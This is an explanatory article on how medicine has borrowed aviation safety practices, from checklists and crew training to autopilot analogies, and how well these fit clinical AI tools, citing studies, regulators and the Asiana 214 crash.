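# What medical AI has borrowed from aviation safety, and how well it works

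## What did medicine take from aviation, and why is AI part of the story?

Doctors and health officials cite commercial aviation more often than any other industry as a model of safety. From about 2000, hospitals copied the checklists, team training and incident reporting that airlines had developed over the previous decades. Doctors, researchers and regulators now also look to aviation for ways to manage clinical AI, meaning software that learned from data and that people use in patient care, for example to read images, predict illness or draft notes. Airlines made a dangerous activity very safe, and they automated much of a skilled job decades before hospitals began to.

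### How airlines keep accidents rare

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million (IATA, 2026). Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board; the count also includes accidents that badly damaged an aircraft without killing anyone. The overall accident rate was slightly worse than the average for the last five years (1.27 per million), but fatal accidents have become rarer over the longer term, falling from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

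Early flying was far more dangerous than flying today. Ouyang recounts in *Stratospheric safety standards* that there were 51 fatal accidents in 1929, a rate that would mean about 7,000 a year at today's volume of traffic. The US Congress had begun to regulate flying with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, and the rest of the safety system developed over the following decades. Medicine has copied, or reformers have urged it to copy, five parts of that system: checklists, crew training, confidential reporting, independent accident investigation and the approval of each aircraft type.

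A cockpit checklist is deliberately short. Fuzier, Izard and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safety in Healthcare* that it includes only items that could cause an accident if the crew forgot them at that stage of the flight, such as setting the flaps before take-off or lowering the landing gear before touchdown. Pilots also do the tasks in each phase in the same order every time, so that they can rely on habit if they are interrupted. If the flaps are still in the wrong position when the crew apply take-off thrust, an alarm sounds.

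Crew training, usually called crew resource management, teaches pilots to divide up tasks, question each other and speak up to a captain. Accounts of it tend to start with Tenerife, where two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in March 1977 and 583 people died. One captain had begun his take-off without clearance and dismissed his flight engineer's doubt. A speaker in Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare wants to fly as high as the aviation industry. Can it?* credits the disaster with ending a culture of "name, blame, shame, retrain". That account is a little too simple, since NASA had opened a confidential reporting system for American pilots in 1976. Much of what crews learn is small habits. A pilot who receives an instruction repeats it back instead of answering "OK". When one pilot changes the heading or altitude, the other confirms it. Below 10,000 feet, crews say only what the flight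 requires.

Confidential reporting collects near misses, which are errors that could have harmed someone but didn't. Pilots who report them receive what Ouyang describes as limited immunity, which means they keep their licences if the unsafe act was unintentional. The wider policy, called just culture, protects people who report honest errors but still punishes recklessness.

An international treaty, the Chicago Convention, makes the state where an accident happens responsible for investigating it. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and can recommend changes, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. A separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has those powers. States follow the treaty less consistently than aviation's admirers tend to suppose. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019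 to 2023 as the treaty requires, and only 19% in Africa.

The FAA and its counterparts abroad also approve each aircraft type before an airline can carry passengers in it, and they review later design changes.

Nobody can say how much each of these practices lowered the accident rate, because they arrived alongside better engines, weather radar and more reliable navigation. The practices also depend on one another. For example, a near-miss report does little good unless someone is responsible for acting on it. A hospital that adopts only one practice may therefore not get the benefit it brought to aviation.

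### Hospitals take up the model

Doctors have known for centuries that treatment can injure patients, but until the 1990s few people tried to count the injuries. In 1994 the American physician Lucian Leape wrote that deaths from medical harm in the United States might amount to "the equivalent of three jumbo-jet crashes every 2 days". In *The Moment of Patient Safety*, a history of the subject in Britain, Sirrs (2024) takes the remark as a sign that aviation was becoming the standard comparison.

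Two official reports then brought the comparison into policy. *To Err Is Human*, which the US Institute of Medicine released in late 1999, estimated that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and it pointed to aviation as an industry that had become safer by redesigning its systems. In 2000 the UK Department of Health published *An Organisation with a Memory*, which estimated that one in ten patients admitted to National Health Service hospitals, more than 850,000 a year, were harmed by their care, and that up to half of these events were preventable. Both sets of figures are extrapolated from reviews of case records in a limited number of hospitals, so they show only the rough scale of the harm.

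Sirrs argues that the new language of patient safety moved attention from the person who made an error to the system around that person. The best-known picture of this is the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm follows when the holes line up. Britain set up a National Patient Safety Agency in 2001 and a national system for reporting incidents in 2003.

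Sirrs doubts that ideas alone brought this about. Lawsuits, tighter management and a series of scandals, including the deaths of children who had heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary, had made it hard to keep trusting doctors to regulate themselves. Officials needed an alternative, and aviation's methods were already available. Most of the evidence on whether those methods work on a hospital ward came later.

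The borrowed habits have since spread to ordinary tasks. At the cancer institute in Toulouse where Fuzier works, nurses programming a morphine pump ask a colleague to check the settings against the prescription. When they hand over a drug, they read its name aloud and show the label, a routine that recently prevented an injection of plain water instead of saline. Surgical teams in many countries use a World Health Organization checklist.

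Medicine has been less successful in adopting other parts of the airline system, such as its control of working hours. International rules limit pilots to 60 hours of duty in any seven days, and in February 2015 an Air France flight from Paris to New York diverted to Manchester to stay within the limits on working hours. Europe also has rules on working time in hospitals, but Fuzier and colleagues note that many staff still work shifts of more than 12 hours and weeks of more than 48.

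### The kinds of clinical AI

Clinical AI products are built in similar ways but otherwise have little in common. Image readers mark a suspected tumour on a mammogram or a polyp during a colonoscopy. Triage tools search incoming scans for emergencies such as strokes and move those patients up the radiologist's queue. Risk scores use test results and vital signs to estimate how likely a patient is to develop a condition such as a dangerous infection. Note-writing tools listen to a consultation and draft the record, and chatbots answer questions from patients or staff. Most products that hospitals use are decision support, meaning that the software advises a clinician, who makes the decision.

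The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiology. Authorisations rose from fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014 to 264 a year between 2023 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. All but 61 of the devices in Mesko's count came through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

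The total is only a rough count of AI products. The FDA's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes whole MRI and ultrasound machines with AI built in, and one product can appear more than once. For example, a program called GBrain MRI has entries for both April and August 2025. The list also misses some devices, because the agency finds them mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries.

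The FDA never reviews much of the AI used in clinical care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), US law excludes from FDA device regulation software for hospital administration and patient records, as well as decision support that lets a professional independently review the basis for its advice. These exclusions cover most note-writing tools and some risk scores.

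According to Mesko, as of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, although patients and doctors consult general-purpose chatbots about health. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it might assess such devices. One approach it put forward is a competence test, loosely based on how physicians train and qualify rather than on how aircraft are approved.

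### Three measures of accuracy

Most studies of these products report sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value. In an invented example, an image reader checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No cancer | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears, here 8,910 of 9,900, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 of 1,080, or about 8%, so eleven in twelve alarms are false.

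Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is among the patients tested. If the same program tested 10,000 people of whom 2,000 had cancer, it would correctly flag 1,800 of them and wrongly flag 800 healthy people, raising its positive predictive value to 69%. Manufacturers and hospitals can also adjust the threshold at which a program raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more disease but produces more false alarms. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides these trade-offs. A program that cleared every person in the table would be 99% accurate but would find no cancer.

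### From the cockpit to the algorithm

*Taking Off with AI*, by Bondi-Kelly, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), is a broad attempt to apply airline practice to AI in health care. The team included computer scientists, lawyers and policy analysts. According to Ouyang, the project began with a worry that biased and opaque models would harm patients who already receive worse care. The paper draws three lessons.

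Bondi-Kelly and colleagues argue that regulators should build feedback loops, so that each failure of a system leads to a change in practice. They propose an independent body, modelled on the NTSB, to audit health AI that malfunctions. They also want a culture of openness that gives people reasons to report failures and discuss them across the health system. Clinicians now often keep quiet for fear of punishment, which can include losing a licence, and the paper suggests offering them the limited immunity that pilots have. Finally, they argue that people who use the software should train, retrain and earn accreditation for it. An airline captain needs 1,500 logged flying hours, and becoming one takes about 15 years, including a degree and years as a co-pilot.

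The paper argues from analogy and tests none of these measures. Some of its parallels are looser than they look. A pilot qualifies on one type of aircraft, while a radiologist may work with several programs from different companies, each of which changes with updates. A pilot who files a report is usually admitting a mistake, but a doctor who reports a bad AI output is often complaining about someone else's product, so immunity is less useful to the doctor. The institutions would also take a long time to set up. The paper notes that Congress took decades to create the American arrangement in which one body investigates and another enforces.

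Aviation is also relevant to AI because of how automation affected pilots. Lindsay Sanneman, one of the paper's authors, told Ouyang about the "growing pains" of the 1970s, when cockpits filled with automatic systems and pilots could lose track of what the automation was doing. More recently, clinical researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital joined flight safety experts to ask how autopilots affected pilots' skills and whether AI will affect doctors' skills in the same way. *Using medical AI as autopilot risks deskilling of clinicians*, in Eye News, describes their work, which also considers where the comparison with flying fails. Medicine would be borrowing a warning here rather than a checklist, and the warning holds only if a clinician using an AI tool is in a position similar to a pilot's.

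Each borrowing therefore has to stand or fall separately, and three questions can decide it.

The hazards of medical AI may only partly match those of aviation. A checklist guards against forgetting, so it may do nothing when an AI image reader misses a tumour because its training data held few scans from that make of machine. A doctor who accepts the AI's result without looking at the scan may be much closer to a pilot who has stopped watching the instruments.

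Aviation reporting systems work because they protect people who report and make someone responsible for reading the reports and acting on them. A hospital can introduce a reporting form without either feature, so the existence of a form doesn't show that the hospital adopted what makes the practice work.

Staff can complete a training course, and even enjoy it, without any change in how many patients die or suffer harm, so studies also need to measure whether patients do better. There is little evidence of this kind even for clinical AI products themselves. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had links to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study that measured outcomes such as death,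 illness or readmission to hospital. The search can miss trials that do not name the commercial product, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. Since researchers have seldom measured whether AI tools help patients, they are unlikely to have measured whether the safety practices used with those tools do.

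## Did checklists work in hospitals, and do they suit AI?

The checklist is the best-known practice that medicine has borrowed from aviation, and most accounts trace it to one crash. On 30 October 1935, Boeing's new four-engined bomber, the Model 299, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, pitched up too steeply, stalled at about 300 feet, crashed and burst into flames. The pilot, Major Ployer Hill, was an experienced test pilot but had never flown this aircraft. He died, as did Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, who was behind him in the cockpit.

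According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, the investigating board ruled out engine trouble and structural failure. It blamed the lock that holds the elevator in place while an aircraft is on the ground. The elevator is the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. The lock was still on at take-off, and the board thought a pilot was unlikely to notice until it was too late to prevent a crash. It couldn't say whether the crew had forgotten the lock, the crew had only half released it, or the mechanism was faulty. But the co-pilot, Donald Putt, said neither pilot had unlocked the controls, in an account that appears in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*. Earlier aircraft used a piece of wood with a red streamer as the lock. The new bomber's lock was internal, so the crew no longer had that visible reminder.

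The Army Air Corps responded with written lists to use at take-off, in flight, and before and after landing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) describes forerunners in American instructions of 1911 and a British squadron's notes of 1918, but pilots had to memorize them.

A cockpit checklist names steps that the crew already knows how to do but will occasionally skip, and it requires someone to confirm each one while there is still time to correct a missed step. Each confirmation also has to be quick. Pilots ordinarily tested the controls before take-off by moving them, which takes a few seconds and would probably have revealed the lock on the Model 299's controls.

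### The hospital studies

Intensive care doctors often place a catheter in a large vein near the heart, and bacteria that get in along it can kill the patient. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) describe an effort to get staff in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, to follow five known precautions: wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible and remove catheters that were no longer needed. Within three months the median rate fell from 2.7 infections to none per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The mean, which a few units with high rates can pull up, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 over 18 months.

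The checklist was one part of a package, though people often describe the whole programme as a checklist. Units put all the supplies on one cart. Colleagues stopped anyone who skipped a precaution, except in an emergency. Teams discussed every day whether each catheter could come out, and they regularly saw their own infection figures. The researchers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. Pronovost and colleagues did not measure which part reduced infections. They could not randomise, because every unit wanted the programme and wanted to choose when to start. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no figures from before they began. Results were similar in the 53 units that reported throughout, so the missing figures probably don't explain the fall in infections.

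The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are steps that people forget, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before surgery. Others are meant to make the team talk, such as having everyone give their name and role and having the surgeon describe what might go wrong. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, introduced the checklist. It compares 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%.

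At those rates, about 56 patients died before the change and 32 after it, which are small numbers for a result that changed practice worldwide. The study had no control group. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers also tracked six basic safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, a modest change in care compared with the near-halving of deaths.

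Ontario provided a much larger test when it began requiring hospitals, in July 2010, to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months of surgery before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months after, covering about 216,000 procedures at 101 hospitals. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. The odds of death after adoption could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% lower to 3% higher, a range consistent with a modest benefit but not with deaths falling by half.

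The US veterans' hospitals tried something closer to what airlines do. They closed operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together, using crew resource management. Staff learned to brief each other before every operation and debrief afterwards, using a checklist both times. Coaches then interviewed each team every quarter for a year. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 trained hospitals with 34 still waiting for the training. Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others.

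That comparison group makes the veterans' study stronger than the other three, but the raw rates are less impressive than the percentages. The trained hospitals began at 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the untrained ones at 15, and both groups finished at 14. Hospitals that start from a bad year tend to improve anyway. But the difference persisted when the researchers matched hospitals with similar starting rates, and each extra quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

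### Poor adoption or weak evidence?

One explanation for the conflict is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist on paper but not in practice. After June 2010 they reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but the province had not required any team training. Lucian Leape, who had made the jumbo-jet comparison in 1994, thought such figures unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In a Dutch hospital that made the list mandatory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Patients in those operations had much lower odds of dying than patients treated before the list was introduced, but the odds for other patients were no better than before. This difference doesn't prove that the list works when teams use it properly, because they are most likely to skip it in an emergency, when the patient is also most likely to die.

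Alternatively, the early before-and-after studies may have overestimated the benefit. Surgical deaths were falling anyway, people work more carefully when researchers are watching, and hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them.

*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019) presents both sides of the debate. David Urbach and Justin Dimick point out that the only published randomised trial took place in two hospitals and found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who led the eight-hospital study, reply that the Ontario researchers measured results too soon and included too many minor operations that hardly anyone dies from. But Ontario's inpatient results weaken the objection about minor operations, because inpatient deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not significant either.

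Haynes and Gawande have better evidence from places that supported their staff. Surgical deaths in Scotland fell by 39% during a national safety programme built partly around the checklist, while deaths among patients who did not have surgery showed no such change. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training cut inpatient surgical deaths by 22%, and the state's other hospitals saw no such fall. But deaths across the state did not change significantly, and hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme may be those that would have improved anyway.

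The two sides agree more than the title of their debate suggests. Haynes and Gawande accept that the checklist's effect may be inseparable from that of the training around it. Urbach and Dimick want surgeons to keep using the checklist to support teamwork. Neither side offers much reason to expect fewer deaths from a checklist that is mandated without training. This matters for AI because most AI checklists have been issued as documents.

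### Checklists for reporting AI studies

The most studied AI checklists are for reporting research. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, covers randomised trials and adds 14 AI items to the 37 in the general CONSORT list. DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in which clinicians use a tool on real patients. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, covers models that diagnose or predict. Checklists suit this task because they are meant to catch omissions. For example, if a trial report omits the software version, a hospital can't tell whether the product on sale is the one that was tested.

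Most trial reports leave out the algorithm's version. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI appeared. The median trial met 90% of the checklist's items, but only 20% of trials met the item on the algorithm's version. Ten trials mentioned using CONSORT-AI, and only three of the 52 journals required or recommended it. Those ten trials had a median score of 96%, against 84% for trials that cited no guideline, but authors careful enough to cite a checklist may write fuller reports anyway.

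Reporting looks worse in trials of generative AI. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 74 reports of such trials, nearly all of chatbots and other language models. Only 12% cited CONSORT-AI, 23% fully reported the AI's version, and none fully reported how the researchers handled poor-quality input. Ko and colleagues scored more strictly than Martindale and colleagues, so the two sets of figures do not show a decline. CONSORT-AI is also partly at fault, because it was written for conventional AI, such as programs that read scans, and has no items for the hidden instructions and settings that shape a chatbot's answers.

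TRIPOD+AI has had little visible effect so far. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) compared 214 abstracts on AI in orthopaedics from the 18 months before the guideline came out with 308 from the 18 months after. The share that gave a margin of error for the model's accuracy went from 18.7% to 16.6%, and no abstract in either period met all four criteria checked. One person did all the scoring, and many of the later studies must have been under way before the guideline came out, so the result is preliminary. Reviews in other fields have found average adherence to TRIPOD+AI ranging from 28% (*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, 2026) to 60% (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, 2025).

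Reporting improves slowly. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check 21,041 trials against the general CONSORT list. Compliance rose from 27% in trials published before 1990, when the list did not yet exist, to 57% after 2010. Singh thinks journals would speed this up by requiring a completed checklist with each submission. None of these studies looked at patients, and a well-reported trial helps patients only if someone reads it and chooses a better tool.

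### Checklists for a hospital switching on a tool

In June 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025). They hoped to reach more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations. They issued guidance in September, and Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance* (2025) lists seven elements in it. The guidance is not binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*).

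Suppose a hospital is about to switch on a program that flags suspected bleeding on head CT scans. The seven elements might apply here as follows.

1. Policy and governance. The hospital names the person who can approve the program and, just as important, the person who can switch it off at three in the morning.
2. Privacy and transparency. It decides what to tell patients about software that reads their scans.
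3. Data security. If scans go to the vendor's servers, the contract limits what the vendor may do with them.
4. Quality monitoring. Each month a radiologist compares the program's flags with the final reports, and someone repeats the initial tests after a software update or a change of scanner.
5. Safety event reporting. A doctor who finds a bleed that the program missed has somewhere to report it.
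6. Risk and bias assessment. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an article in the medical journal JAMA, breaks this element into tasks. The hospital asks the vendor for its data on bias and for a model card, a short factsheet on how the model was built and tested. It then tests the program on local data and repeats the bias audit regularly.
7. Education and training. The same article recommends training for each role and written guidance on each tool. Here, emergency doctors would learn that a scan without a flag is not a scan that someone has cleared.

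Most of these guard against real omissions. A busy hospital could easily forget to test a program on its own scanners, or leave nobody in charge of updates. But they are very different from the items on a pilot's list. "Test on local data" is a project that takes weeks, and the hospital can do it badly and still tick the box. If the radiologists collect 200 old scans, of which 20 show a bleed, and the program finds 18, its measured sensitivity is 90%. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 68% to 99%. With 200 bleeds and the same sensitivity, the range would narrow to about 85% to 94%.

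The guidance is also loosely worded, and CHAI says that hospitals can interpret it to suit their circumstances. That makes sense for a small rural hospital, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a hospital has done what an item requires. In 2026 CHAI published more detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate. CHAI developed the playbooks with over 100 healthcare organisations, according to 24x7's *CHAI Releases Governance Playbooks*. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes the certificate as recognition for hospitals that can show they have governance, safeguards and monitoring in place. Nobody appears to have compared patients' outcomes in hospitals with and without the certificate, which may be too new for that. Ontario's experience with checklists is a reason not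 to assume that the certificate improves outcomes.

The list also gives no method for finding risks that nobody has thought of yet. The medical algorithmic audit, which Liu, Glocker and colleagues proposed in The Lancet Digital Health in 2022, is an attempt to provide one. It adapts an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis. Auditors go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail and what would happen to the patient. In the usual engineering version, engineers then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores.

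For the CT program, a missed bleed in a patient whose metal clip distorts the image might score 9 for severity, 3 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 216. An alert that arrives twice might score 2, 6 and 1, which multiply to 12. The scores are guesses, used mainly to decide what to test first. The auditors would then look for patterns in the program's errors, check its results in subgroups of patients and test it on deliberately difficult images. They can find weaknesses that nobody had listed, which the hospital can then add to the list. The method needs time, data and expertise, and a small hospital may have none of these to spare.

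### Checklists at the moment of use

A clinician looking at an AI result is in the position most like a pilot's. With a short checklist for the CT program, a radiologist might check whether the software has processed this scan, whether it is designed for this type of scan and patient, and whether they looked at the images before the result. Each check takes seconds. The last is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine. Such checklists seem to be largely untested, and no trial appears to have compared the number of missed diagnoses with and without one.

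A more basic objection is that a wrong AI output doesn't leave a skipped step for anyone to notice. The radiologist can answer yes to all three questions even when the program has missed the bleed. Airlines have another kind of list for when something breaks. Fuzier and colleagues describe the "do-lists" that pilots turn to after an alarm, once they have the aircraft under control. A hospital could write one for the day the AI server fails, covering who reads which scans and in what order. But a missed bleed sets off no alarm that would prompt anyone to use such a list.

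The objection goes slightly too far, because surgical teams use their checklist to catch wrong answers as well as forgotten steps. If the operating schedule lists the wrong knee, the team can find the error by comparing the schedule with the consent form, the mark on the skin and what the patient said before the anaesthetic. The check works because those sources don't depend on the schedule. Radiologists sometimes have independent evidence too. If a patient arrives with a sudden, violent headache and the program flags nothing, a checklist item such as "does this result fit the patient?" could prompt a second look. An earlier scan can also prompt one.

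Often there is nothing to compare the program's result with. A woman who comes for a routine mammogram has no symptoms, and she may have no earlier mammogram. The only way to check the program's answer is to read the images, which is the radiologist's whole job and takes more than a few seconds. A hospital can still put "read the images yourself" on the checklist, so that a radiologist who doesn't has skipped a step. But following that step uses up most of the time the program was supposed to save, and a radiologist can tick it off after only a glance.

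## How far is clinical AI like an autopilot?

An autopilot does less than the word suggests. The crew select a heading, an altitude and a speed, and the system continuously measures how far the aircraft is from them and moves the controls to correct the difference. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, describes an autopilot in ordinary use. An Air France jet was cruising through light to moderate turbulence. The autopilot was holding its path, and a separate system, the autothrust, was reducing thrust to bring the aircraft to the speed the crew had chosen. When the autopilot disconnected, a warning light came on and a "cavalry charge" alarm sounded in the cockpit.

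Automatic systems in aircraft also have written limits. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) give the example of autoland in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, the work by eye doctors and flight safety experts that Eye News described. The specification for autoland, which lands the aircraft automatically, includes the strongest crosswind it can handle, and pilots may not use it in anything stronger.

Unlike an autopilot, an AI that reads medical images has no target to hold. It produces a judgement, such as "probable tumour here", and no instrument shows a moment later whether it was right. A biopsy may settle the question in a few weeks, or nobody may ever find out. The product's label sets limits, such as the type of scan and the age of the patient, but it usually omits the most important one, which is how far the hospital's patients and scanners can differ from those the model was built on before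 its accuracy falls. Researchers call such a difference distribution shift, and it does not trigger an alarm.

Risk scores are even harder to check. If a program gives a patient a 30% chance of a dangerous infection, neither outcome proves it wrong, so staff can judge it only over hundreds of patients. Its alarms warn that a patient may be ill, and they continue as before even if the score becomes unreliable. Language models are the least like an autopilot. They answer almost any question a user types, and a false answer can read as fluently as a true one.

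Some clinical AI indicates when its output is uncertain. *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* describes software that scores sleep recordings and sends a clinician the stretches it is least certain about. This helps when the program's uncertainty rises along with its errors, but errors it makes with high confidence are not sent for review.

### What Bainbridge saw in 1983

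Even a true autopilot leaves people with an awkward job. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the cockpit. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, both of which people do badly.

Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person can keep watching something for only about half an hour if very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over from the automation requires manual skill, which fades without practice, and a sense of what the process is doing, which takes time to build up. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to develop that sense. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because something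 has usually gone wrong when a person has to do it.

Bainbridge's argument about decisions bears most directly on medicine. A company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. She called this "an impossible task" for the human monitor, because if the computer weighs more factors, and does it faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

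How much of this carries over depends on the product. Radiologists can usually take their time over a scan, so most image reading has nothing like an emergency takeover. Checking the output can still be hard. A doctor can easily inspect a spot that a polyp detector has marked, but the detector doesn't help her find the polyps it missed. A risk score that combines dozens of test results is closer to the impossible task, because a nurse can't redo the calculation in her head. Bainbridge also cites an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. A radiologist who reads every image in full and then reviews the program's marks could have the same problem.

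In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and warned that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. Autopilots sometimes fail obviously, but when AI misreads a medical image, its wrong answer usually looks the same as a right one.

### Levels of automation

The word "automated" covers very different divisions of labour. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out the best-known way of separating them, a ten-point scale, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

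They then applied the scale separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A product can therefore rate high at one stage and low at another. The placements below are approximate.

| | Gathers data | Analyses it | Chooses | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot in cruise | High | High | High | High |
| Program that measures lung lesions | None | High | None | None |
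| Polyp detector | None | High | Low | None |
| Stroke triage tool | None | High | Medium | Reorders the queue |
| Retinal screening program | None | High | High | None |
| Automated insulin pump | High | High | High | High |

Most clinical AI is highly automated only in the second column. *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (Lyell, Coiera and colleagues, 2021) sorted the machine-learning devices that the FDA had approved by February 2020 into three simpler groups. According to slides from IMDRF (2022), an international forum of device regulators, 12 devices supplied information such as lung volume, 23 assisted with a decision, and 14 decided in place of an expert. The FDA's list is now much longer, so the mix may be different.

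The rules for devices in the middle group are simple but hard to follow. One of these devices, Cardiologs, identifies abnormal heart rhythms. The slides quote an instruction that clinicians must not use the AI's output as their primary interpretation, but nothing physically prevents a busy doctor from doing so. The section on trust covers experiments on what doctors do in practice.

### Asiana 214: the crew thought the automation was on

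On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco in clear weather. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the pilot at the controls tried to descend faster by changing the autopilot mode. But the aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel, so the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that this put the autothrottle, which had been managing the speed, into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed.

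At 500 feet the speed was briefly the correct 137 knots, but the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing at that point. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but they didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. It struck the seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

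The crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident, through a feature that the aircraft's manuals did not mention. The 777 had a display called the flight director for each of the two pilots. With the autopilot off, switching off both displays at once would have returned the autothrottle to controlling speed. NTSB slides show that the crew switched off one but never had both off together. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member and former airline pilot, said he did not think the crew incompetent. In remarks reported by AOPA, an American pilots' association, he said the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do. The board blamed the crew's poor monitoring, but it also listed the system's complexity and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors. It asked the FAA to review how the 777 controls its speed and to have specialists work out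 requirements for alarms that would warn crews of low energy.

The clinical equivalent is a doctor who relies on a check that the software isn't performing. For example, a head CT program might skip a mislabelled scan, and the radiologist might assume the scan wasn't flagged because the program found nothing wrong.

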